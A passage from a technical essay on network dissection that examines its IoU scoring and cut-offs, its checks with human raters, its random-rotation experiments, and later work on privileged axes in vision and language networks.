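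The sums leave out images with no label in the concept's category. In the remaining images, activation on an unlabelled pixel counts as an error. This could be a problem for parts. If an image has a label for a person's head but none for a car's wheels, a wheel unit's score drops when it activates on the wheels. Bau and colleagues considered ignoring unlabelled pixels, but noted in their code that this did not work well.

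### From scores to unique detectors

After scoring a unit on every concept, the method labels it with the concept that has the highest IoU. Suppose tables cover 30,000 pixels in the example above, and 1,500 of the unit's active pixels are on them. Its IoU for "table" is 1,500/33,500, or 0.04, which is lower than its IoU for "lamp", so the method labels the unit "lamp".

A unit is a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04. The method measures a layer's interpretability by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

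MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a results page on the project's website, lists all 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on Places205. Sorting the list by category gives these totals:

| Category | Detectors | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 53 | 32 |
| Texture | 35 | 20 |
| Scene | 8 | 7 |
| Part | 3 | 3 |
| Material | 2 | 1 |
| Color | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 102 | 64 |

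The best match is a car unit with an IoU of 0.19, and only 16 units have scores that round to 0.10 or more. There is no gap in the scores at the 0.04 cut-off. Another 16 units score between 0.035 and 0.04, so lowering the cut-off to 0.035 would raise the number of detectors from 102 to 118 and the number of unique detectors from 64 to 70.

One of the six extra concepts would be "lamp". This copy of AlexNet has a unit whose best label is "lamp", but its score is slightly too low, so the official count includes no lamp detector.

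Counting distinct concepts keeps duplicate detectors from raising the result. MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* gives an extreme example from early in training. Of the 384 units in conv4, 166 were detectors, but they matched only 20 concepts, and at least 19 units were labelled "grass". In conv5, an early snapshot in MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* had 88 detectors, almost as many as the 102 in the later snapshot, but fewer than half as many concepts.

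The released code doesn't always follow the rule of one label per unit. The script for the summary charts takes a unit's best label in each of the six categories and counts every label with an IoU above 0.04. A unit with an IoU of 0.09 for "wheel" and 0.05 for "car" adds to both the part count and the object count. The totals in these charts can therefore be higher than if only each unit's top label were counted.

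### What changed in 2020

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues kept the basic method but doubled the size of the masks, from the top 0.5% of a unit's values to the top 1%. They also wrote the score as a ratio of probabilities:

$$IoU_{u,c} = \frac{P_{x,p}[\,s_c(x,p) \wedge (a_u(x,p) > t_u)\,]}{P_{x,p}[\,s_c(x,p) \vee (a_u(x,p) > t_u)\,]}$$

Here $u$ is the unit, $t_u$ is its threshold, and $p$ is a position in the enlarged map of image $x$. The function $s_c(x,p)$ is 1 if the segmentation network that replaced the human masks detects concept $c$ at $p$, and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

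This is the same score in different notation. In the lamp example, a random pixel has a 0.002 probability of being in both masks and a 0.015 probability of being in at least one, so the ratio is again 0.13. However, the segmentation network labels every image, so the method no longer has to leave out images that lack labels in the concept's category.

The minimum IoU cut-off stayed at 0.04. The script *dissect_all.sh*, which runs the analysis for several networks, sets this value at the top, along with 0.01 for the share of active positions.

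### How strict the cut-off is

The cut-off IoU of 0.04 looks very low, since a program with this score would be useless for ordinary image segmentation. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the cut-off surprisingly low and objects that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. It adds that even the best units they show reach only about 30%. The example units on Bau and colleagues' project page score from 0.058 to 0.293.

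Part of the explanation is the fixed size of the masks. Let $m$ be the share of the counted pixels in the unit's mask, and $p$ the share that the concept covers. The overlap can't be larger than the mask, and the union can't be smaller than the concept. So if the concept is larger than the mask,

$$IoU \leq \frac{m}{p}$$

With $m$ = 0.005, a concept that covers 12.5% of the pixels has a maximum IoU of exactly 0.04. If walls covered more than 12.5% of the pixels, a unit could not qualify as a wall detector even if it were active only on walls. In the lamp example, the maximum is 5,000/12,000, or 0.42, so the unit's 0.13 is about a third of the maximum.

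It also helps to know what a unit would score by luck. If its active pixels were scattered at random, a share $mp$ of all pixels would be in both masks, and the expected score would be approximately

$$IoU_{chance} = \frac{mp}{m + p - mp}$$

For a concept that covers 1% of the pixels, the chance level is about 0.003, so the cut-off is 12 times that. The table repeats the calculation for concepts of other sizes, with $m$ = 0.005 throughout. The last column shows how much of the unit's active region must be on the concept for a score of 0.04.

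| Concept's share of pixels | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU | Active pixels needed on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 81% |
| 12.5% | 0.005 | 0.04 | 100% |

(In the top row the concept is smaller than the mask, so the maximum is $p/m$ instead.)

A detector's active pixels fall on its concept at least eight times as often as chance would predict, whatever the concept's size. In that sense the cut-off is stricter than it looks, especially for common things like floors and sky. The critics have a better case for small concepts, where the term "detector" can be generous. A unit can qualify as a detector of something that covers 1% of the pixels even if 88% of its active region is on other things.

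The chance figures also apply to one concept at a time, while each unit's result is its highest score across 1,197 concepts. Some of those scores will be high by luck, particularly for rare concepts, where one or two photographs can supply most of the overlap.

A score well above the cut-off doesn't guarantee a good label. Unit 759 in one of GoogLeNet's layers scores 0.144 for "airplane", more than three times the cut-off, but Zhou and colleagues say it responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets.

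The 2023 critique also says that only a small fraction of ResNet's units exceed 0.04, which seems to be an underestimate. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, report 774 object detectors in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on Places. If this is ResNet-152, which has 2,048 units in that layer, object detectors alone make up 38% of them.

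### Some categories have an advantage

The mask covers 0.5% of all pixels in Broden, but its share of the counted pixels can differ because each category uses different images. The difference is greatest between textures and colors.

Photographs with texture labels make up at most about a tenth of Broden. If a unit is active mainly on these photographs, its mask covers up to 5% of their pixels, ten times the usual share. Its maximum score for a common texture can then be much higher than you would expect from the table.

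This doesn't help colors, because every image has color labels, so $m$ stays close to 0.005. With eleven color names, the average color covers 9% of the pixels, so its maximum IoU is 0.055. A unit for a color of average frequency would have to be almost perfect to exceed 0.04, and a unit for a very common color couldn't exceed it.

This may be partly why the conv5 layer listed above has 35 texture detectors and only one color detector, for red, and why none of its 256 units is labelled "wall", although walls are among the most common objects in indoor photographs. But color may also be of little use in a late layer, and the 2014 experiments suggested that walls don't help much in telling scenes apart. The counts alone aren't enough to separate these explanations from the effect of the maximum.

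Doubling the mask to 1% also doubles the maximum score for large concepts, to 0.11 for an average color. In 2020, Bau and colleagues found units for eight of the eleven colors in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 with the larger mask. This is consistent with the smaller mask having hidden color detectors, but VGG-16 also has twice as many units in that layer as AlexNet, and the images were different.

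Bau and colleagues describe IoU as an objective confidence score that is comparable across networks. This is reasonable for a single concept, since a car unit in AlexNet and a car unit in VGG-16 are tested in nearly the same way. But the scores aren't comparable between different concepts in the same network. A ceiling unit with an IoU of 0.05 may be close to its maximum, while a lamp unit with the same score is probably a mediocre lamp detector.

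### When a horse unit becomes a brown unit

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the labels depend on the choice of the top 0.5%. They repeated the analysis with shares from 0.25% to 4% on conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205. The method found fewer objects with the smallest masks, and more units got labels for colors, textures and other general concepts as the masks grew.

Two of their examples are a unit for paintings and a unit for horses. Each gets the expected label with small masks, but "brown" is the best match for both when the masks are large.

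The arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose horses cover 3,000 of 1,000,000 pixels and brown covers 120,000, and that both scores use the same images. The figures for the unit below are invented:

| | Top 0.5% | Top 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Active pixels | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Active pixels on horses | 500 | 1,000 |
| Active pixels on brown | 3,000 | 16,000 |
| IoU for "horse" | 0.067 | 0.024 |
| IoU for "brown" | 0.025 | 0.111 |

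The unit is the same in both columns. As its mask grows, the horse score falls because horses are rare and most of the added pixels are on something else. The brown score rises because brown is so common that a small mask can cover only a small part of it.

Both labels are accurate. The unit's values are generally higher on brown things, and its highest values are often on horses. Zhou and colleagues chose the small mask to bring out the more specific preference, but a label then describes only the top 0.5% of a unit's values. If later layers also use the unit's moderate values, "horse" leaves out much of the information the unit passes on.

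The cut-off of 0.04 is a separate choice. Bau and colleagues say that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. They don't give the counts for other cut-offs, so it's hard to tell how close any two networks came to swapping ranks. The claim is plausible for large differences, such as the one between AlexNet and ResNet. It applies only to comparisons between networks, and whether a particular unit counts as a detector can easily depend on the cut-off, as with the lamp unit that scores just below 0.04.

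### Checking the labels with people

A high IoU is useful only if people looking at the unit would agree with its label. Bau and colleagues tested this agreement with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places205.

The human labels were the 2014 descriptions. Three people described each unit. If they agreed, the researchers used the most common description. Otherwise, they used the one from the most confident writer. They counted a unit as interpretable, and included it in the main comparison, only if other workers accepted its description.

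In the main comparison, a worker saw a word or short phrase and 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted. The worker then answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the highlighted patches. Some phrases came from people and others from network dissection. The researchers mixed them at random and didn't tell the workers which was which.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Approval of human labels | Approval of network dissection's labels |
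|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Workers rejected automatic labels more often than human ones, but the gap narrowed from 45 percentage points in conv1 to 20 in conv5, the highest layer. Bau and colleagues call the automatic labels in conv5 comparable to human ones. That seems a little generous, since workers rejected 29% of the automatic labels there and only 9% of the human ones.

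Zhou and colleagues break the conv5 results down by type of concept:

| Type | Interpretable units | Approval of human labels | Approval of network dissection's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Color | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |

The automatic labels did slightly better than the human ones for scenes, though with 21 units this could easily be chance. The automatic labels were clearly weakest for textures, which make up a third of the detectors in the conv5 list discussed earlier. A large part of a layer's total may therefore come from the type of label that people trust least.

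All of these percentages leave out the units that people couldn't interpret. In conv5, workers approved the automatic labels of roughly 138 of the 194 units compared, and the other 62 were excluded. Approval across the whole layer would have been 54% if workers had rejected all 62 of those labels, and 78% if they had accepted them all. The true figure is probably closer to 54%, because a unit that three people couldn't describe is unlikely to have an obvious label in Broden. For conv1, approval would have been 22% if workers had rejected the labels of all the excluded units.

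As in 2014, workers also saw only each unit's strongest responses, so they couldn't notice when a unit missed its concept. IoU counts those misses, so the two checks complement each other. The published results also include no wrong labels as a control, which makes it hard to know how often workers were too lenient. For example, someone who sees 15 patches and the word "crosswalk" may say yes because the patches have stripes.

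But the results suggest some labels below 0.04 are good. Neither paper says the comparison was limited to detectors. If it included every interpretable unit, and if this network had about as many detectors as the copy with 102, workers must have approved at least about 30 labels that the cut-off would exclude.

### What the count favors and what it misses

Layers with more units tend to have more unique detectors, a bias that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Each extra unit may match a concept that no other unit has matched, and it can never lower the count.

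Zhou and colleagues report 81 detectors for 40 different objects in AlexNet and 774 detectors for 84 objects in ResNet-152, with both networks trained on Places. ResNet has eight times as many units in the layer examined, so the number of detectors grew roughly in line with the number of units, while the number of different objects only doubled. ResNet scores far higher on the official measure, but it has only about four different objects for every 100 units, compared with about 16 for AlexNet.

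Dividing the number of distinct concepts a layer matches by its number of units also biases the comparison against wide layers. Broden has a limited number of concepts, and fewer still are useful for recognizing scenes. A wide layer will therefore match some of them several times, and its ratio will be low even if every unit has a clear meaning. Zhou and colleagues report both figures, and VGG-16 rather than ResNet ranks first by the ratio. They prefer the plain count because it better reflects the variety of concepts in a layer. That makes sense for measuring how much of Broden's vocabulary a layer covers, but the count is a poor guide to how likely a given unit is to be interpretable.

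The count also misses concepts that several units represent together. Suppose lamps cover 12,000 pixels, and each of 24 units is active on a different 500 lamp pixels and on 4,500 other pixels. Each unit's IoU for "lamp" is 500/16,500, or 0.03, so none of them is a lamp detector. Together, however, they are active on every lamp pixel. If their other active regions overlap little, the next layer could learn to combine the 24 units into a good lamp detector.

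Bau and colleagues expected this to happen at least sometimes. They cite earlier work in which a concept often corresponded to a combination of units. A low count therefore doesn't mean that a layer lacks information about lamps or beds.

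## Rotating the unit basis

At each position in an image, the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 layer produce 256 numbers. These are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis per unit. The axes form the unit basis, and network dissection normally tests only these directions. But any weighted sum of units is also a direction in the space. For example, 0.6 times unit 13 plus 0.8 times unit 40 gives a number at every position, and the method can score the resulting activation map against "lamp" or "grass" just as it scores a unit's.

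If nearly every direction matched some concept, a unit's label would reveal little about how the network organizes information. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that this was the case, because they found no difference between single high-level units and random combinations of them. Bau and colleagues treated this as the default assumption and tested it against an alternative:

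1. Interpretable concepts lie in most directions. Units match concepts only because they are directions like any other.
2. Interpretable directions are unusual, and training aligns them with the units.

Replacing the units with a random new set of axes can distinguish the two hypotheses. If the first is correct, the new axes should match different concepts, but the number of unique detectors should stay about the same. If the second is correct, that number should fall.

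### Rotating all 256 axes together

Bau and colleagues ran this test on the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. They used a rotation, which turns all the axes together and keeps them at right angles. If $f_j(x)$ is the value of unit $j$ for image $x$ at some position, the value on the new axis $i$ is

$$r_i = \sum_{j=1}^{256} Q_{ij}\, f_j(x)$$

where $Q$ is a 256×256 matrix of weights, the same at every position. The rotated layer also has 256 activation maps, so the researchers could count its unique detectors in the usual way.

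Network Dissection drew $Q$ uniformly at random from SO(256), the set of all rotations in 256 dimensions, by applying the Gram–Schmidt procedure to a matrix of normally distributed random numbers. The procedure takes the vectors one at a time, subtracts any part that lies along the earlier ones, and scales what is left to length 1. It favors no particular set of axes because a vector of normally distributed numbers is equally likely to point in any direction.

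The squares of the 256 weights for each new axis add up to 1, so a typical weight is 1/16, or about 0.06. The largest is usually only about 0.2, so each rotated axis mixes nearly all the units, and no single unit dominates.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell significantly in both networks, so the first result was not due to the choice of one random matrix. The Places365 network lost more, which they attribute to it having more unique detectors to begin with.

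Bau and colleagues also tried smaller rotations, written $Q^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of turns in 128 separate planes, each by its own angle, and $Q^\alpha$ turns each plane by a fraction $\alpha$ of its angle. At $\alpha = 0$ the axes are the original units, at $\alpha = 1$ they are fully rotated, and applying $Q^{0.5}$ twice gives $Q$. The Schur decomposition, a standard matrix factorization, makes these fractional powers easy to compute. The number of unique detectors decreased as $\alpha$ grew, whereas under the first hypothesis there would be no trend.

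For five concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit with the best axis of a rotated layer. For most, the unit had a higher IoU and more consistent top images. For heads, however, the rotated axis's top images looked highly consistent, and only its lower IoU over the whole dataset showed that it was a worse detector. Someone who judged directions by their top images alone could easily conclude that random combinations are as good as units.

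### Rotation loses no information

A rotated layer might seem less interpretable because the rotation has damaged it in some way. A short proof rules this out. Write the original network as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is everything up to conv5 and $g$ is everything after it. The rotated layer is $r = Qf(x)$. For any rotation, $Q^T Q = I$, so multiplying by the transpose $Q^T$ undoes it. Now define a new second half of the network, $g'(r) = g(Q^T r)$. Then

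$$g'(r) = g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The new network gives the same output as the old one for every possible image. Distances between activation vectors are also unchanged, since for any two vectors $a$ and $b$

$$\|Qa - Qb\|^2 = (a-b)^T Q^T Q\,(a-b) = \|a-b\|^2$$

The two networks are equally accurate but have very different numbers of detectors, so Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability is neither an inevitable result of discriminative power nor a requirement for it.

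The proof shows that suitable later layers exist, but not that training would find them. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it would, using an AlexNet trained on Places365 with an accuracy of 50.3%. They froze the layers up to pool5, then reinitialized and retrained the three fully connected layers. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original pool5 values and to 51.7% with randomly rotated ones. The 0.2-percentage-point difference is small compared with the gain from retraining.

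This is roughly what theory predicts. The first retrained layer multiplies the pool5 values by a weight matrix $W$, and with the weights $WQ^T$ it would produce the same results from the rotated values. If the random starting weights favor no direction and training uses ordinary gradient descent, every update in the rotated run is the original update multiplied by $Q^T$, so the two runs are statistically equivalent. The check therefore confirms the proof, but it would probably have succeeded whatever the units represented.

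### Why mixing units lowers the count

Rotation can remove detectors without removing information. Suppose, for example, that a unit's mask covers 0.5% of all pixels and lies entirely inside a concept that covers 1%. The unit's IoU with that concept is 0.5/1, or 0.5.

The highest values on a rotated axis come from places where units with large positive weights are active. These units may respond to different things, so the new mask can contain bits of several concepts. If it is split evenly among $k$ separate concepts that each cover 1% of the pixels, the IoU for each is

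$$IoU = \frac{0.5/k}{1.5 - 0.5/k} = \frac{1}{3k-1}$$

| Concepts sharing the mask | IoU for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.043 |
| 9 | 0.038 |

The score falls below the cut-off of 0.04 when an axis mixes nine concepts. About half of the 256 weights on a rotated axis are positive, so the axis could easily mix more than nine.

Most real units start with a score much lower than 0.5. If a unit has an IoU of 0.10 with a concept of the same size, splitting the overlap among three concepts lowers the IoU to about 0.03. Few detectors in the Places205 layer score as high as 0.10, so even slight mixing would remove most of the layer's detectors.

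The 80% fall in the number of detectors therefore depends partly on the cut-off. If rotation lowered every detector's IoU from 0.05 to 0.03, the scores would fall by 40% but the count would fall to zero. The experiment shows that far fewer rotated axes qualify as detectors, not that the average axis matches its best concept 80% less well. Some of the remaining detectors may also match their concepts by chance, as some unrotated units may.

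### ReLU and the privileged basis

Since the later layers could work equally well with rotated values, it isn't obvious why training would line concepts up with units in the first place. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, start from a case where it wouldn't. Take a network with two layers and no nonlinear step, so that its output is $W_2 W_1 x$. For any rotation $O$,

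$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 O^{-1})(O W_1)\,x$$

The first layer can be rotated in any way and the second can undo the rotation, so a unit in this network could represent almost anything without affecting the output.

ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. For example, two units might have the values (3, 1) for one image and (4, 0) for another. ReLU leaves these values unchanged because none is negative, so the next layer can distinguish the images. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees before applying ReLU gives two new values for each image. The first is the sum of the old values divided by √2, and the second is their difference, second minus first, divided by √2. The images then have the values (2.8, −1.4) and (2.8, −2.8). ReLU replaces both negative numbers with zero, so both images become (2.8, 0), and no later layer can distinguish them by these units.

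The network still produces the same output if we reorder its units, or if we double a unit's values and halve the weights applied to them, since ReLU(2x) = 2ReLU(x). The number 13 in "unit 13" is therefore arbitrary, unlike the direction of the unit's axis. In AlexNet, the pooling step after conv5 also treats each unit's map separately, which is a second reason the unit axes are special.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a basis privileged when there is an incentive for features to align with its axes, though it adds that they often don't. The paper contrasts this with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. There is no reason to expect any single number to mean anything, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman".

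Brown and colleagues tested whether a network can recover from a rotation applied before the nonlinearity. They used a small convolutional network that correctly classified 92% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They multiplied the first layer's values by a random orthogonal matrix before the nonlinearity, froze the layer, and retrained everything after it. They then repeated this for each later layer in turn.

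The retrained layers couldn't undo the rotations. Error rose significantly, especially after rotations of later layers, and the increase was similar to that from replacing the frozen layers with untrained random weights. Rotating a single layer also increased the error. In their retraining check, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues applied the rotation after ReLU and pooling had already acted on the original axes.

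The rotation harmed the network only because Brown and colleagues froze the rotated layer. If they had also retrained its weights, the layer could have learned to undo the rotation. The result therefore shows that the trained weights fit the axes the nonlinearity acts on. It doesn't show what each axis represents, or whether a person could name it.

### Moving the axes of the activation function

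If ReLU and similar functions cause the alignment, moving the axes on which they act should move the alignment too. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this in small autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the image from that list. The images were handwritten digits or small photographs.

Bird replaced the usual activation functions with new ones whose axes mostly pointed between the units. In one network with 24 units, tanh, which limits values to between −1 and 1, acted along 48 other directions. No activation function came immediately before the layer under study. Otherwise, the limits on tanh's output could have produced clusters even if training had no effect.

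To look for alignment, Bird swept a narrow cone through planes defined by pairs of the new axes and counted the activation vectors inside it. In the 24-unit network, the cone included vectors within about 26 degrees of its center. After training, the count rose whenever the cone passed over certain axes of the new function. This pattern did not appear before training, and the vectors did not cluster around the ordinary unit axes when the function acted along different ones.

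The experiment is good evidence that the activation function causes the clustering, because Bird changed the function's axes and the clusters moved with them. But these networks are much smaller than AlexNet, and while the peaks included around 90% of the images in some planes, there was almost no pattern in others. Clustering around an axis also doesn't mean that the axis matches a concept, although Bird found some units that responded to particular groups of images.

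Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, asked whether the usual axes help a network perform its task. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, 100 with the AlexNet architecture and 80 with a smaller one. They trained each network both to classify images and to make one of its layers either as similar as possible to the same layer of a reference network or as different as possible, using a similarity measure sensitive to individual units. For every layer, the networks that matched the reference were significantly more accurate, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

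This fits the idea that some axes work better than others with a given activation function. However, the similarity measure also reflects how a whole layer arranges the images. A network could have maximized its difference from the reference partly by arranging the images worse, and that, rather than its axes, might explain its lower accuracy. Rotation avoids this problem because it changes the axes but not the arrangement.

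### Do separately trained networks find the same axes?

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, derive conditions under which two networks trained on the same task must have matching units. They distinguish two kinds of agreement:

- Weak alignment means that a linear formula, possibly with added constants, converts one network's values in a layer into the other's. The formula can mix units freely.
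- Strong alignment means that each unit in one network matches a single unit in the other, apart from scale.

Their first theorem shows that strong alignment can follow from weak alignment, although it sounds like a much harder condition. If two networks are weakly aligned in two adjacent layers, every unit that the task uses in the earlier layer must have a match. For ReLU, a unit counts as used if its value before ReLU crosses zero on the task's images and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight.

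ReLU is flat below zero and slopes upward above it, so the next layer's response has a crease where a unit's value passes zero. A linear formula can stretch or tilt the space but can't remove a crease. If linear formulas connect the two networks both before and after ReLU, their creases must line up. Each unit the next layer uses produces its own crease, so these units match too.

The theorem also gives a minimum for the share of matching units:

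$$\text{share of matching units} \geq \frac{m}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of units in the layer, and $m$ is the fewest used units such a network needs to solve the task to a given accuracy. If a task needs at least 200 used units in a layer of 256, at least 78% of the units must match. In this sense, a hard task creates privileged axes. An easy task that needs 20 guarantees matches for only 8%.

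A second theorem covers networks with no redundant units. If two such networks are weakly aligned in their final layer, the alignment generally spreads backward, one layer at a time. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that real networks may not meet this condition. They also assume that training doesn't steer networks toward rare exceptions where the theorem fails, and they leave checking both assumptions to future work.

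Some evidence supports the starting point. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments on networks similar to AlexNet, trained on ImageNet from different random initial weights. The networks were close to weakly aligned before each nonlinear step, less aligned after it, and more aligned again in the next layer.

But Brown and colleagues found much less agreement between individual units. They trained pairs of ResNets from different starting weights, reordered the units of one to match the other as closely as possible, and measured how well the matched units correlated. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed the result. Except in the narrowest networks, trained pairs matched less well than untrained pairs. They conclude that the basis matters, since a network can't use an arbitrary one, but that many different bases work equally well.

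These results don't necessarily contradict the theory, because a very wide network may have many redundant units. But they make it harder to apply the theory to ordinary networks without checking its assumptions. They are also compatible with the finding that retrained copies of AlexNet have similar numbers of detectors.

Comparisons with rotated axes give more support to the idea that axes are shared. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues studied several kinds of brain data and convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025; full study published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). They found consistent axes across people, across networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks that process the same sense.

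Khosla and colleagues probably reach a different result from Brown and colleagues partly because of their baseline. They compare a trained system's original axes with random rotations of those axes, so the original axes only have to match better than randomly rotated ones. This can happen even if most units have no close counterpart in another network.

This approach is useful for network dissection because it needs no list of concepts. In the 2017 experiment, Broden's labels could have happened to suit the unit axes, for example because people label the kinds of objects that also help networks classify scenes. A match between two networks, or between a network and a brain, can't depend on what people chose to label. It can also reveal shared axes that Broden has no label for, though it doesn't provide names for them.

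### Random directions and the best directions

The 80% drop is strong evidence against the first hypothesis, because random axes would have done about as well as units if most directions matched concepts. The drop is weaker evidence for the second, because it doesn't show that units are the best directions in the layer.

In 256 dimensions, it is easy to do better than random axes. If a layer had 1,000 excellent concept directions, all lying between the unit axes, a random axis would be nearly perpendicular to almost all of them. Its chance of coming within 60 degrees of any one would be less than one in a trillion. Ten random rotations give only 2,560 axes, so almost certainly none would come that close to any of the 1,000 directions. The experiment would therefore show a large drop whether or not these better directions existed.

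Combining similar units might give better directions. For example, a direction with a weight of 0.41 on each of the 2014 scene network's six lamp units, and zero on every other unit, might match the class "lamp" better than any one of those units. A random rotation would almost never produce that combination.

A fairer test would try random rotations and also search for the best one. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (November 2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues did this for 12 language models from six families, most of them transformers. They applied $Q^\alpha$ as Bau and colleagues had, but replaced the labelled images with three kinds of target: the units of other language models, the brain responses of people reading sentences, and linguistic features such as correct grammar or how pleasant a word's meaning is.

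For each target, they found the single axis that correlated with it most strongly on one set of sentences or words, then measured the correlation on another set. The average correlations for the first two kinds of target were:

| Target | Original axes | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Units of other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

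The differences are small but consistent. The original axes did better for all 12 models in both brain experiments and for all 12 pairs of models. For the linguistic features, the average advantage ranged from 0.018 for grammar to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people perceive a word's meaning through each of the senses. Depending on the feature, 9 to 12 of the models showed an advantage.

It would be a mistake to compare these figures directly with the 80% drop in AlexNet, because an average correlation has no cut-off.

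To find the best rotation, de Varda and colleagues adjusted $Q$ step by step to increase the correlation with a target, then tested it on sentences or words not used in the search. The fitted rotation beat the original axes for every model and target. The gap was large when the targets were other models or linguistic features, and smaller when they were brain data. A single rotation fitted to all the linguistic features did about as well as a separate one for each. They call the original axes "partially canonical", meaning better than random axes but well short of the best.

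The original axes seem to be closer to ideal in vision networks. According to de Varda and colleagues, the axes of the networks and sensory brain areas that Khosla and colleagues studied come much closer than those of language models to the rotation that best matches another network or brain. This suggests that units are a reasonable choice for dissecting a network like AlexNet, but it doesn't test that choice directly, because the rotation that best matches Broden's concepts could be different.

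The language model results also count against ReLU as a complete explanation. The researchers studied the residual stream, the running total to which each block of a transformer adds its output. No nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one at a time, and the theory of Yamins and Nayebi predicts no privileged axes there. Yet across five sizes of the Pythia language model, the average advantage of the original axes grew during training from 0.003, which could be chance, to 0.014.

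Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, found something similar in image models. They used each model's units to predict one person's brain responses to photographs, then repeated the prediction with only the most important units. In some transformers, a small set of original units predicted the responses better than an equally small set of randomly rotated axes, even though no nonlinear function acted on the layer's output. One architecture also had more specialized units after training on images paired with text, or without human labels, than after training to classify ImageNet.

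Both groups suggest the optimizer, the program that updates the weights, as a possible cause. Adam, a common optimizer, adjusts its step size separately for each weight, so it also treats the original axes differently from rotated ones. The optimizer is less likely to explain the result for AlexNet, because AlexNet's standard training recipe uses gradient descent with momentum, which treats original and rotated axes the same way. ReLU and pooling are more plausible causes there. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that batch normalization, a step that rescales a layer's values during training, may make it easier for a network to rotate its axes.

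How interpretable the unit axes are may also depend on the architecture. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal research essay by Cammarata, describes experiments with InceptionV1, which the dissection papers call GoogLeNet. Almost none of the units in the last layer of the original network were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata argues that the original design and weak tools made the units look like arbitrary mixtures, and that researchers can study units directly instead of searching for other directions.

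If this holds for other networks, methods that label units are better justified than the language model results suggest. But a unit that is easy to interpret can still match a concept less well than some combination of units.

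## Which concepts appear at which layer

Bau and colleagues ran the rotation test only on conv5, but they dissected all five convolutional layers of AlexNet. They found, as most researchers expected, that colors and textures dominate conv1 and conv2, while more units that detect objects and parts appear by conv5.

The most detailed counts by layer come from people. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues sorted the 2014 descriptions of an AlexNet trained on Places205 by type, and counted only units whose descriptions new raters had accepted. These counts rest on human judgment, with no use of IoU:

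| Type of description | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Colors and textures make up 96% of the interpretable units in conv1 and 18% in conv5. As a share of all units in each layer, which accounts for the layers' different widths, object units rise from 2% in conv1 to 9% in conv2, 28% in conv3, 33% in conv4 and 45% in conv5. The largest jump is between conv2 and conv3.

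Color units fall from 38% of conv1 to 5% of conv4. Texture units make up roughly a fifth of each of the first four layers and drop only in conv5, to 9%. The share of textures therefore doesn't shrink gradually as the share of objects rises with depth.

The two object units in conv1 are doubtful, since a conv1 unit depends on a patch only 11 pixels wide, and raters approved their descriptions only half the time. Some of the 36 "color" units in conv1 may also respond to edges, because the table has no row for edges or lines and the workers in 2014 used a group that combined simple elements with colors.

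### The same layers scored by IoU

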